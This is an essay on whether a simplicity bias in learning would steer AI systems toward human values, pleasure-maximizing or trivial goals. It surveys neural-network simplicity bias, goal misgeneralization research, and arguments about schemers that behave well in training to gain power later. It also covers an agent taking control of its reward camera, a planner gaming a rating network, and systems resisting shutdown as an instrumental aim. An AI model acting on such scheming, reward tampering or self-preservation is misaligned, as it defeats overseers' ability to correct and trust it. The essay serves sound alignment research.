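# Would a bias toward simple goals favour human values, pleasure or something trivial?

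## The argument from simple structures to simple goals

More than one explanation usually fits the same data, and many kinds of learners tend to settle on a simple one. Computer scientists call this tendency *simplicity bias*. Philosophers have recommended something like it for centuries under the name of Ockham's razor, and in the 1960s mathematicians made it precise enough to calculate with. A newer question is whether the same bias affects what a mind wants as well as what it believes. If it does, minds with separate origins might end up wanting similar things. It would then matter whether they wanted the many things that people care about, pleasure alone, or something that no person would think worth having.

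A *goal* here is something a system steers toward for its own sake. Riding the bus is not a goal for someone who takes it only to visit a friend. To state a goal exactly, theorists write it as a *utility function*, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the system prefers. For a system that wants only paperclips, the function returns the number of paperclips. A *bounded learner* is a system that learns with limited memory, data and computing time, which includes every animal and every computer.

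With those terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Bounded learners favour simple structures, because simple structures cost less to find, store and use.
2. Simple structures are few, so learners that search independently come upon the same ones.
3. A mind's goals are structures too, and the same preference may select among them.
4. Different minds may therefore come to share goals, and the goals they share will be simple ones.

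### Minsky's two principles

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, gave a well-known statement of the claims about knowledge that make up the first half of the argument. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), he asked whether people could converse with beings from another planet. He thought they could, provided the aliens wanted to cooperate, because both sides would think in similar ways. He gave two reasons.

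One of them, which he called *economics*, is that every problem-solver works under limits of space, time and materials, so every intelligence has to develop symbols for objects, causes and goals, and ways of remembering the procedures that worked. The other, which he called *sparseness*, is that every evolving intelligence will eventually hit on certain special ideas, because they are much simpler than anything else that could do the same job.

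Minsky's evidence for sparseness was an experiment with Turing machines, which are abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a finite table of rules. He and his student Daniel Bobrow listed the possible rule tables and looked at what the first few thousand machines did. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most fell into a loop. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one longer. Minsky concluded that a similar but not identical way of counting must be so much more complicated that a mind searching through simple processes would meet ordinary counting many times before it met the alternative.

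Minsky explains why there is nothing nearby by counting. A short set of rules can generate a vast world of consequences, but there are few short sets of rules, so most such worlds have no short set behind them. If the consequences are changed slightly, there is usually no small change to the rules that would produce the new version. In arithmetic, for example, if 139 and 145 were the same number, then 6 would equal zero, 4 plus 5 would equal 3, and the system would be useless for keeping track of real things.

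Delahaye and Zenil (2008) describe a similar but more careful experiment in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*. They ran all 4,096 Turing machines of a very small class, and separately all 256 of the simplest cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each update based on their neighbours. They then counted how often each short string of zeros and ones came out. Among three-digit strings, 000 and 111 made up about 87 per cent of the Turing machines' output. When they grouped each string with its mirror image and its negative, the groups ranked alike by frequency for both kinds of machine. This somewhat supports the view that different processes reach the same simple things first, though three-digit strings are very different from ideas.

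Minsky described his own arguments as very weak. He expected sparseness to fail at some level of complexity, because complicated things can vary in many ways. He also warned that introspection is a poor guide to what is simple. Standing on two feet feels easy, for example, but it depends on very complex machinery in the brain. His case is therefore strongest for things about as simple as counting, and weaker for more complicated ones.

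### Measuring simplicity

The usual way to compare the simplicity of goals is by *description length*, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies a thing in a chosen language. Neth (2022) gives an example in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*. A two-line program can print zeros forever, but a program that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones also needs a counter and a condition. The second program is longer, so the string it prints is more complex.

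A *simplicity prior* turns these lengths into weights, which say how seriously to take each option before any evidence comes in. An option whose shortest program is K bits long gets a weight of roughly 2^-K, so each extra bit halves it. (The full version, due to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, adds up the contributions of all the programs that produce the thing, so having many programs helps as well as having a short one.) Suppose that goal A takes 100 bits to specify and goal B takes 110. Then:

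weight of B / weight of A = 2^-110 / 2^-100 = 2^-10 = 1/1024

Ten bits is little more than one character of text, but it lowers B's prior weight by a factor of about a thousand. Twenty bits would lower it by a factor of about a million. If the prior governs beliefs, the data would have to be 1,024 times likelier under B than under A to offset the ten-bit difference and make the two equally probable.

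The problem is that description length depends on the chosen language. Programming languages differ in what they treat as basic, so something that takes a page in one may take a word in another. A theorem limits how much this matters. Any program written for one language will run in a second language if an interpreter is added, and the interpreter's length is the same whatever the program does. Changing the language therefore shifts every description length by at most a constant. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes that this additive constant becomes a multiplicative one on the scale of weights.

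As Delahaye and Zenil point out, the constant can be as large as one likes, and for any two strings one can construct a language that reverses which of them is simpler. Even a modest one-kilobyte interpreter is about 8,000 bits long, while the gap between A and B was ten bits. One can therefore learn little from a claim that some goal is "simplest" without knowing the language, unless the gap is far larger than the constant.

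A standard reply, given by Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, is that the choice of language matters only for short sequences of data. They argue that predictions become independent of the language as the sequence grows, and that a learner that starts with a large stock of background knowledge is already mostly unaffected by the choice. Neth accepts that ideal Solomonoff learners converge in this way, but objects that no one can build one, because no program can compute the prior. We can build only approximations, and computable approximations do not always converge.

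I think this is a more serious problem for the argument than it may look, because the argument is about bounded learners, which have only approximations. The claim of independent discovery could still be true, but it cannot rely on the general theorem. It needs a more specific basis, such as learners having similar built-in languages or facing similar problems.

### From what a mind knows to what it wants

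Others extended Minsky's argument from shared ideas to shared goals. Minsky held that the *concept* of a goal was universal, because any mind needs it to manage its time. Minds can share that concept without sharing goals, just as two rival armies share the concept of victory without having a common aim. He also allowed that once aliens had developed far beyond the stage of survival and expansion, we might be unable to sympathize with what they thought important.

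The extension is somewhat plausible. A system has to represent its goal somehow, and if one learning process shapes all of its representations, there is no obvious reason why a preference for short ones would exclude goals. But the parallel could fail in at least two ways.

Observations can correct a learner's beliefs, but they may not correct its goals. A learner that measures simplicity in an odd language predicts badly at first, then improves as it sees more data. A paperclip-maker can't learn from observation that paperclips were the wrong thing to make, unless there are moral facts for it to discover. Training can correct a system's behaviour, but several goals may produce the same good behaviour in training, and then the data can't be used to tell which goal the system has learned. The learner's bias therefore affects its goals more than its beliefs. That could strengthen the pull toward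 simple goals. It also makes the choice of language matter more, since there is less data to offset its effect.

Goals may also have no description length of their own. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, doubts that a trained system must have a neat "goal slot" separate from the machinery that achieves the goal. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks for a million years in return for a fortune he can give away at the end. During that time, a device adjusts his brain to make him better at stacking. Carlsmith suspects that the man would end up loving well-stacked bricks. If values mix with skills and habits of attention in this way, it is hard to say which part of the system a preference for simple goals would act on.

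Experiments on this are recent and small. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a given shape and colour in a maze, some with one such object and some with two in succession. They then put 108 of these agents into mazes containing pairs of objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object each agent went for. Training had not settled how an agent should choose, but the choices were fairly orderly. A model that gave each object a single score for each agent correctly predicted about 90 per cent of choices between unseen pairs.

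So even these tiny systems had something one can reasonably call a goal, and it went beyond what training required. But the content of that goal gives the argument less support. The agents cared more about shape than colour, as earlier researchers had found for the type of image-processing network inside them, and "cross" is not a shorter description than "red" in any neutral sense. What the agents learned to pursue in the first stage of training also persisted through the second, and where the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the final preferences a good deal. This evidence suggests that a learner is biased toward whatever stands out to it, which depends on its build and history. It is therefore not obvious that two minds with different builds and histories would end up with the same goals.

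### The fork

Suppose, though, that the argument goes through and separate minds are drawn toward the same simple goals. Is that good news?

Every mind finds the same arithmetic, and nobody objects to it. An optimist can argue that perhaps some moral ideas, such as fairness or concern for others, are like arithmetic in that any capable mind will arrive at them. In that case, a system built without much attention to its values might still come to good ones.

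A pessimist accepts the same mechanism but draws the opposite conclusion, based on the *complexity-of-value thesis*, which holds that what humans value cannot be compressed into a short rule that a powerful optimizer could safely pursue. If the thesis is true, a bias toward simple goals favours simpler goals over human values. One such goal is maximizing pleasure, which at the limit means filling space with *hedonium*, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resource. Another is a goal with no worth to anyone, such as making endless copies of some small physical pattern.

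A simplicity prior could favour a worthless goal over a good one by an enormous factor. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses a 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness as an illustration. If a worthless goal takes 10 bytes, the gap is 990 bytes, or 7,920 bits. The good goal's weight relative to the worthless one is then 2^-7920, a decimal with more than 2,300 zeros after the point. These figures are only illustrative, since both lengths are invented and a real learner would not follow the prior exactly. But if the gap is anything like this size, even a modest bias towards simplicity could outweigh many other considerations.

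Arbital also says that if a system that pursued real value were barely more complex than one that maximized diamonds, building a good one might not be especially hard. Optimists and pessimists therefore disagree largely about the description length of a good goal and about which language to measure it in.

### Which minds are possible and which are likely

Both sides sometimes appeal to the *orthogonality thesis*, but it settles less here than people expect. Bostrom (2012) formulated the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that, in principle, how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit on what it ultimately wants. A highly intelligent system might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi forever. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and a mind that urgently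 wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. Under this narrow definition, the orthogonality thesis can hold even if there are objective moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, because a system could be very good at planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp those facts.

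Bostrom says in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis implies that nearly any pairing of intelligence and goal is logically possible, not that a given pairing would be easy to produce. The word "orthogonal" misleads some readers because statisticians also use it for uncorrelated quantities. A loaded die can still land on any of its six faces. Similarly, it could be possible for a superintelligent mind to have any goal, even if most of the superintelligent minds that people or training processes actually produced had goals from a small part of the range.

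So the orthogonality thesis neither refutes the argument for shared goals nor supports the pessimist's version. It does mean that some optimists are wrong to infer that a mind's goals must be good just because it is very intelligent. Claims about which goals are likely need a further premise. Bostrom supplies one in passing when he remarks that it would be easier to create an AI with a goal like counting sand than one with human-like values. But his remark is about what designers can build in, and a learning process that arrives at its own goals may or may not favour simple goals in the same way.

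## Where a pressure toward simple goals would come from

Most of the evidence that learning favours simplicity comes from artificial neural networks. A network turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers, called *parameters*, which start out random. Training changes them in small steps, each of which reduces the network's errors on some examples. The standard method is *stochastic gradient descent*, or SGD.

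A large network could fit its training examples in an enormous number of ways, most of which would fail on new ones. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) mentions a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 of 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that gets those 992 right gets nearly all the others wrong, yet the network could solve problems it had not seen. Researchers do not agree on a full explanation of why training avoids the useless fits, but a preference for simple functions is probably a large part of it.

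### Networks with random parameters

Early evidence came from untrained networks. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, took a small network with seven inputs and one output, each either zero or one. The inputs have 128 combinations, so a function here is a list of 128 outputs, and there are 2^128 possible lists, or about 3 × 10^38. They set the network's parameters at random, up to ten billion times, and counted how often each function came out.

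Some functions came up again and again. If every function had been equally likely, the researchers would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice. From the shape of the curve, they estimated that the most and least common functions differ in probability by about 39 orders of magnitude. They measured each function's complexity with a Lempel-Ziv method, which looks for repeated stretches in a list, much as file-compression programs do. All the common functions had low complexity.

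Training tends to favour simple functions because many settings of a network's parameters produce the same function, and simple functions have vastly more settings than complicated ones. If training starts at a random setting and adjusts it until the network fits the examples, it's much more likely to end up with a simple function than a complicated one.

The experiment could not show that this bias is why trained networks work, because the researchers could not remove it and see what changed. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found a way to weaken it. In networks whose units respond to their inputs along a particular S-shaped curve, drawing the initial parameters from a wider range makes complicated functions more common. They trained such networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations until the networks made no errors, then tested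 them on the other 64, repeating this from 1,000 random starts.

About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly. A learner that picked among them with equal probability did no better than chance on the test half. Networks with the strong bias did well when the target function was simple, and networks with the weaker bias did significantly worse on the same targets. When the target was very complicated, both did badly. The function that the strongly biased networks learned most often was usually simpler than the target.

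Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so complex functions were still more likely as a group. In the strongly biased networks, the probability of a single function fell roughly as 2^-K, which almost exactly cancelled the growth in their number.

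The same researchers found a similar pattern in networks that classified handwritten digits and small photographs, where weakening the bias again led to more errors. These networks were too large for the full calculation. The researchers' results also come from classification tasks, and they suspect that much of the recent progress in large language models comes from other biases, which the training procedure introduces. A bias toward simple functions is therefore well supported in small networks and plausible in large ones, where it may be one of several influences.

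### What the mathematical bound adds

Writers on this subject often cite a theorem, which Carlsmith gives in roughly this form:

P(f) ≤ 2^(-K(f) + O(1))

Here P(f) is the probability that random parameters produce the function f, K(f) is the function's description length, and O(1) is a constant that does not depend on f. If the constant were zero, a function with a 30-bit description could come up at most about once in a billion draws.

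This bound is only an upper limit on how common a function can be, so it doesn't prove that networks prefer simplicity. It prevents complicated functions from being common, but doesn't require simple ones to be. It would still have held if all 2^128 functions in the experiment had been equally likely, and then there would have been no simplicity bias. Valle Pérez and colleagues, who used a version of the bound with an approximate measure of complexity and two adjustable constants, say that the theory does not prove a network is biased, but predicts what the bias will look like if there is one.

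Carlsmith also worries that the theorem may be trivial. Given any probability distribution, one can design a code that gives likely things short names and unlikely things long ones. Likely functions then count as simple in that code, whatever they are like. Even a network that mostly produced functions we would call bizarre could satisfy the theorem, because the description of the network would supply the code. Carlsmith had not studied the result closely and notes that Mingard thinks it is not trivial. He finds the experiments more interesting because they use Lempel-Ziv complexity, which nobody derived from the network.

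Belrose and Pope object to a similar circularity in arguments about goals. If "simple" means "short in a language that gives short names to likely hypotheses", then it just means "likely", and the claim that training favours simple goals means only that training favours the goals it favours. A simplicity argument can predict something only if we can measure simplicity before knowing what training produces.

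### From functions to goals

The functions in these experiments are tables of responses, so evidence that networks favour simple functions is not yet evidence that they favour simple goals. A simple goal can require very complicated behaviour. The aim of chess fits in a sentence, but nobody can write out the table of moves that best achieves it. A simple habit, such as always turning left, may also serve no particular goal.

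The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger connects the two with a sum, which Carlsmith describes:

complexity of system ≈ complexity of world model + complexity of optimizer + complexity of goal

A system's *world model* is its learned representation of how things are and what follows from what, and its *optimizer* searches for actions that achieve its goal. Suppose two candidate systems have the same world model, a billion bits long, and the same optimizer, a million bits long. The first system's goal takes 100 bits and the second's takes 120. The systems' total lengths differ by only 20 bits, but under a simplicity prior this makes the first about a million times as likely as the second.

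For this to work, the shared parts have to cancel almost perfectly. If the system with the longer goal could manage with a world model shorter by one part in ten million, it would save 100 bits and become the simpler of the two. Carlsmith gives a reason to expect such differences. Hubinger's sum was part of an argument about *schemers*, systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later. A schemer has to work out when to behave and when to defect, and this reasoning may take up parameters that an honest system does not need. Different goals generally call for different skills and knowledge, so the rest of the system is unlikely to stay exactly the same. The gap between the goals may also be smaller than their full descriptions suggest, if the world model already contains the concepts they use.

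The sum also leaves open what "complexity" means. Hubinger means the length of the program that would result from rewriting the network's algorithm in an ordinary programming language. Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters the network uses to carry out the algorithm. Rewriting brings back the problem that description length depends on the chosen language, whereas counting parameters doesn't require a second language.

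Another pressure toward simplicity may come from a network's limited number of parameters. If an algorithm uses fewer of them, more are left for other tasks, which should improve performance and raise the reward. Carlsmith finds this the most convincing reason to expect training to favour simplicity. The pressure applies to parts of a system as well as to whole functions, so it could act on goals more directly than the bias of random networks does. But this is an argument about what would be useful, and I know of no measurement of how strongly the pressure acts on a trained system's goals.

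The experimenters used neither measure. They used Lempel-Ziv complexity, which describes a list of outputs, not the algorithm behind it. A short program can generate the digits of pi, for example, but a Lempel-Ziv compressor finds little repetition in them and rates them as complex. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that several measures of complexity were correlated in their small network, though they differed in which regularities they could detect. Belrose and Pope point to another tendency, which is that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change. A goal could be simple on one of these measures and not on another.

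### Whether a network has a goal to simplify

Hubinger's sum treats the goal as a separate part of the system. Belrose and Pope doubt that trained networks will have such a part. In their view, a network learns a collection of habits that different situations trigger, and its "goal" is people's summary of the resulting behaviour. They call this *goal reductionism*.

They support it on engineering grounds. A system that could pursue any goal it was given would have to keep a lot of information that was useless for its present goal. Training a whole network for one task is usually more efficient than assembling it from reusable parts. They therefore expect SGD to produce specialized machinery in which goals and skills are mixed together.

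They also argue that an inner goal might not control what a system does. They imagine a hospital planner that uses a language model to generate many possible operation plans and picks the one that a second network rates as least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If it considers enough plans, they expect it to choose one that the second network rates wrongly, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They do not expect it to blackmail the hospital's managers, even though its inner objective is short and it searches hard. Their prediction is plausible if the second network has only learned the surface features of past plans, but less convincing for a system that understands what causes lawsuits and uses that understanding to choose.

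Belrose later explained that the argument against separate goals was a fallback for readers who were not persuaded by the essay's main objection to counting possible goals. That argument matters more here, because a pressure toward simple goals needs separate goals to act on.

Arguably, a goal can be real without being stored separately from everything else in the mind. A student who wants to become a doctor probably has no separate part of her brain for this aim, but it explains years of varied behaviour, much of which would change if she gave it up. Similarly, Brown and Young could predict most of their agents' choices from one score per object, whether or not the agents stored those scores internally.

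If a goal is a summary of behaviour, as goal reductionism holds, a bias toward simple behaviour would still affect which goals fit a system. The experiments on random networks are more relevant on this view because they measured behaviour. But a bias toward simple behaviour would favour goals that are simple to carry out, such as going to the right, over goals that are simple to state. Maximizing pleasure is simple to state, but carrying it out across a large and varied world would take very complicated behaviour, so the experiments give little support to the prediction that advanced systems will want hedonium.

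Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument. A network that has merely memorized its examples could do something trivial everywhere else, such as always answer zero, while a network that has learned the real pattern must keep giving complicated answers. Simplicity should therefore favour memorizing, but this is not what happens. The parody underestimates the complexity of the memorizing network, which needs a way to handle its examples, a rule for everything else and a test to tell which case it is in. This makes it longer to describe, just as a program that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones is longer than one that keeps printing zeros. The results of Mingard and colleagues also count against the parody, since the networks with less simplicity bias did worse on new cases.

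### Beliefs have facts to match

Simple theories tend to predict well because the world is regular. This gives engineers a reason to build learners that favour simplicity, and it may be part of why SGD succeeds. Carlsmith observes that this reasoning does not apply to goals. Unless some form of *moral realism* is true (there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks), there is no true goal for a simple goal to approximate. He compares a training process that favoured simple goals anyway to a person who doesn't believe in moral facts but still prefers a simple morality because simple theories are more often right on other subjects.

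This removes one justification for the bias, but the bias could exist without it. The random networks had no task, and so no truth to match, but any given simple function was still far more likely to come up than any given complicated one. If the parameters that encode a system's goals behave like the rest, they may favour simplicity whether or not it serves any purpose there. (Whether simplicity is evidence for a moral view, and whether a system might simplify its own goals by reflecting on them, are separate questions.)

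### Prior against evidence

During training, rewards can correct a goal in roughly the way that observations correct a belief. A simple calculation shows how much correction it would take. Suppose that the goal the designers intend has a simpler rival with a 20-bit advantage in prior weight, and that each training example favours the intended goal by half a bit. That means the behaviour that earns reward is about 1.41 times as likely from a system with the intended goal as from one with the rival. After n examples the rival's remaining lead, in bits, is:

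20 − n/2

The lead disappears after 40 examples. After 60, the intended goal is ahead by 10 bits, or about 1,000 to 1, and after 80 by about a million to 1. Because the prior advantage stays fixed while the evidence keeps growing, a million-to-one advantage matters less than it seems to.

The result depends on how many of the examples distinguish the goals. If only 2 per cent of examples provide the half bit, it takes about 2,000 examples to cancel the rival's advantage. If none do, the rival is still a million times as likely after a billion examples. Training is not the exact weighing of evidence that this calculation assumes, but Mingard and colleagues report that SGD gives similar results in many networks.

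*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) gives a well-known example. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and going to the right-hand end required the same behaviour. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents could still handle the obstacles, but they often missed the coin and went to the end of the level.

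The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. As the share of these levels rose, the agents became less likely to ignore the coin. According to a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes was enough to fix the problem. Shah and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to find coins throughout the level.

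According to the same comment, this success was not guaranteed, because astronomically many strange rules would have fitted the altered levels and failed elsewhere. An agent could, for instance, have learned to seek the coin only at the heights where it had appeared in training. The agents learned to seek the coin, presumably because the strange rules were more complicated. Simplicity bias may therefore have helped to produce the right goal once the data ruled out the simplest mistake, just as it may have helped to produce the wrong goal when the data allowed it.

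The CoinRun result is consistent with the calculation but does not test it, because nobody measured the two goals in bits. The network may have learned "go right" because that type of network detects walls and edges more easily than coins, not because "go right" is shorter in any general sense.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) made the role of rare examples more exact in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They consider a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. Real training stops when performance is close enough to the best possible. Suppose it stops within 2 per cent of the maximum, and the cheese is away from the corner in only 1 per cent of mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 per cent, so it can count as fully trained. They prove that this can happen whenever the share of levels that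 distinguish the two goals is no larger than the allowed shortfall. The theorem does not predict which goal the mouse will learn, and a bias toward simple goals could decide that.

Their remedy is to keep choosing the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of what it could achieve. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the training process moves the cheese away from the corner, so that the mouse loses reward by ignoring it. They prove that an idealized version of this method prevents the failure. In their experiments, existing approximations resisted it better than ordinary training did, though not in every case. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) describes a different approach, in which an agent trained with the coin on the right continued to learn in levels with the coin elsewhere. It reportedly learned to pursue the coin without receiving any reward information in those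 levels.

Another option is to distrust simple solutions when a problem is hard. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends this because problems that took nature millions of years to solve are unlikely to have trivial answers. Its method detects shortcuts with a deliberately weak network, which has probably found one if it does well on a hard problem. This suggests designers can partly counteract a bias toward simplicity if they know which simple solutions to worry about.

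These remedies are harder to apply to the goals at issue here. Designers can easily move a coin and reward the agent correctly afterwards. But the situations that best separate human values from maximizing pleasure may be ones in which a system has enough power to remake the world, and designers cannot safely include those in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the distinguishing situations are available and that the reward in them is reliable. The CoinRun agents were also nowhere near capable of scheming. Another comment on Belrose and Pope's essay raises the possibility that a capable schemer would give the right answers in training whatever its goal was. Even well-chosen examples might then provide almost no evidence about that goal.

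### Drawing a goal or taking the shortest

A preference for simple goals could work in two ways. Training might find the simplest goal that fits the data, or it might arrive at a goal at random, with simpler goals more likely. People often switch between these accounts, but they lead to very different predictions.

Suppose the shortest possible goal takes 10 bits, and ignore the training data. A learner that minimizes length always adopts that goal, while one that draws from a simplicity prior whose weights add up to one adopts it with probability 2^-10, or 1/1024. The shortest goal can be more likely than any longer one and still be very unlikely, because there are so many others.

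Mingard and colleagues' strongly biased networks behaved this way before training. Each simple function was far more likely than each complicated one, but there were so many more complicated functions that a random draw was about equally likely to land at any level of complexity.

This matters a lot for the claim that separate minds will come to share goals. Two learners that minimize length in the same language will agree. If they instead draw their goals independently, the chance that both get the 10-bit goal is about one in a million. The chance that they agree on any goal is at most 1/1024, since no single goal is more likely than that. Training data could make agreement more likely by ruling out most of the alternatives, but then the minds would agree largely because they had similar training.

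Carlsmith gives an example that makes it look doubtful that training would select the simplest possible goal. Suppose "maximize hydrogen" were the shortest long-term goal for a system with a detailed world model. If training selected very strongly for simplicity and the path it took did not matter, we should expect the system to want hydrogen, even if it was trained only to collect gold coins. Carlsmith is sceptical of this, and notes that common stories about schemers involve goals closer to their training, such as wanting gold things in general.

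The evidence that SGD resembles random sampling also favours the view that training draws a goal from a weighted range of goals rather than taking the shortest, at least for the networks researchers have checked. Carlsmith does not assume that SGD chooses models in exact proportion to their simplicity, and the path that training takes could also matter. But if drawing is closer to the truth, showing that some worthless goal is the shortest would not show that a trained system is likely to have it. One would need to know how much of the total weight belongs to worthless goals as a group, and how much of that weight survives training.

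## Which goals are shortest to describe

Comparing the weight of worthless goals with the weight of good ones requires at least a rough idea of how long each goal's description is. English is a poor guide because a short phrase can stand for a long definition. "Maximize happiness" is two words, but a program that pursued happiness would need a way to recognise it and a rule for adding it up.

### Adding up and applying everywhere

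Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, suggests that simple goals tend to add up over separate parts of the world, so that a system can judge each part alone and sum the results. He suggests they also tend to have broad scope, with no arbitrary boundary on where they apply.

A utility function can be much shorter to describe if value adds up across parts of the world. Suppose the world has 100 plots of land, each with or without a garden. There are 2^100 possible worlds, or about 10^30, and an arbitrary utility function would need a separate number for each. If every garden adds the same value, the function can simply count the gardens. If pairs of gardens can also raise or lower each other's value, the function may need another 4,950 numbers, one for each pair of plots.

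But additivity alone does not make a goal short to describe. If each of the 100 plots had its own price, the utility function would be additive and would still need 100 prices. Most of the reduction in length comes from using the same rule everywhere. Many things people value are neither additive nor covered by one rule. A second copy of a novel adds less to a library than the first, and the worth of a friendship depends on what two particular people have done together over many years.

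Ngo compares making as many squiggles as possible in one room with making them over a much larger region. (A *squiggle* is a small physical pattern, meaningless to humans, that a system might try to copy without limit.) People's idea of a room depends on human norms and has awkward edge cases. A boundary taken from physics, such as the region that light leaving here could ever reach, is cleaner. Ngo had earlier suggested that a goal with no limit at all would be simpler still, but dropped the idea after another researcher pointed out that unbounded utility functions break standard rules of rational choice.

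A narrow goal also has to include a location. The observable universe has space for about 10^79 rooms of 50 cubic metres, so picking out one of them by coordinates takes about 260 bits, and specifying a time takes more. But for a system whose cameras are all in that room, "here" may take almost no bits to specify. The argument that simplicity favours broad goals is therefore weaker for learned goals than for goals written out in coordinates. Ngo himself describes arguments about which goals are simpler as vague and speculative.

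### Goals with no worth

The shortest utility function gives every outcome the same number, and a program for it needs only one instruction, such as "return zero". But a system with this function has no reason to prefer one action to another, so it has a goal only in the formal sense. If its behaviour depended on that goal, it would act at random and earn little reward, and training would soon change it.

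A more serious candidate is a high number in the *reward register*, the place in a computer's memory that holds the system's score. The definition of this goal has to identify the register and cover cases that never came up in training. For example, it has to specify which chip counts if engineers move the system to new hardware, and whether a bigger number is better if the system must first build a bigger memory to hold it. Many networks never receive their reward as an input, because the training procedure uses it only to adjust their parameters. Such a network would have to infer that the register exists before it could have a goal involving it.

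Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, explain how a system might come to pursue the number anyway. They imagine a box whose screen shows how good the state of the world is, and a camera that reads the screen and passes the number to an agent as its reward. The agent's past experience fits two hypotheses equally well: that its reward depends on the state of the world, or that it depends on the number the camera reads. The agent could test this by holding a piece of paper with a higher number in front of the camera. They argue that an advanced agent is unlikely to start with a strong bias toward the hypothesis its designers want, and that after the test it would have a reason to take control of the camera.

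This argument requires only that the number not be much more complicated than the thing it measures. But the agent in the example already wants reward and is unsure only about what produces it, which it can find out by experiment. The argument doesn't help predict what a system will want if training has not made it a reward-seeker.

The training objective may also be short to describe. In *Simplicity arguments*, Carlsmith cites a claim by Hubinger and others that minimizing the error in predicting the next piece of text is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. Carlsmith is unsure why this goal would be much simpler than seeking reward.

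Specifying squiggles means defining the pattern and how closely a copy must match it. The length of the description depends mostly on the pattern. A hydrogen atom is just a proton and an electron, but listing the type and position of every atom in an arbitrary cluster of 100 could take thousands of bits. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety writer best known for this example, expects squiggles to be small because, if each copy scores one point, a system maximizing its score will make the smallest copies that count. Their small size would then come from the system's efficiency, not from a bias toward short descriptions.

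Even a goal that may sound basic, such as a system's own survival or power, requires a definition of the system. For example, scrapping the machine an AI runs on would end the AI if it is defined as that machine, but not if it is defined as an algorithm with copies elsewhere. Power is harder to define, because measuring how much a system could achieve requires weighting the things it might want to achieve. It would also be hard to tell from behaviour that a system had either goal. As Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will*, systems with almost any final goal would have reason to preserve themselves and acquire resources, so a system that resisted being switched off might be doing so in order to pursue another goal, such as obtaining hydrogen.

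### Whether pleasure is simple

People do value pleasure, and some philosophers hold that nothing else is worth having for its own sake. Utilitarians, who think that people should produce as much welfare as possible, disagree about whether welfare is pleasure or something broader. Ngo treats their main answers as different trades between simplicity and the values people already have:

- An objective-list theory counts many goods, such as knowledge and friendship, and has to define all of them.
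- A preference theory needs only a definition of preference. The price is that a wish to count blades of grass matters as much as an equally strong wish to raise a child.
- A hedonistic theory counts only pleasure and gives up everything else that people care about.

Ngo adds that once scientists can describe pleasure at the level of brain circuits, maximizing it will be a kind of squiggle-maximizing, where the squiggle is whichever small circuit best produces happiness.

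Hedonism clearly comes out shortest if one counts the items that each theory values. It is less clear that it does once the definitions are included. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written on AI and ethics, points out that even theories of this kind leave many choices open, and that changing one of them can produce a dramatically different goal. Some of his examples are:

- *What counts as pleasure.* A program might store its pleasure as a number in a register. It is unclear whether storing a number ten times as large would make the program ten times as valuable, or how much value a complex mind would lose if someone gradually stripped away its memory and intelligence.
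- *How to count minds.* If two computers run exactly the same happy experience, there may be twice as much pleasure, or there may be only one experience that happens to run in two places.
- *Infinite worlds.* If the universe already contains infinitely many happy beings, another million leave the total unchanged. If it contains infinite pleasure and infinite pain, the sum can depend on the order in which one adds them.
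- *Totals or averages.* To raise the total, a system would make as many happy minds as possible. On an average view, one ecstatic mind scores as well as a galaxy full of them.

Pointing to existing people and animals as examples of happy beings doesn't settle these questions, because hedonium might resemble none of them.

The list shows that hedonism is vague, but a vague goal doesn't necessarily need a long description. Suppose there are five open questions with four possible answers each. Choosing each answer takes two bits, so ten bits can pick out one of 1,024 exact versions of hedonism. The full description is longer because the answers need definitions too, but some of those definitions are short. For example, adding up pleasure is simpler than averaging it, because an average also requires a count of the minds.

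A learner with a simplicity bias could therefore end up with a simple version of hedonism without resolving any of the philosophical disputes. The vagueness of "pleasure" is a bigger problem for the idea that minds will come to share goals, because two systems could both maximize pleasure and still aim for very different universes.

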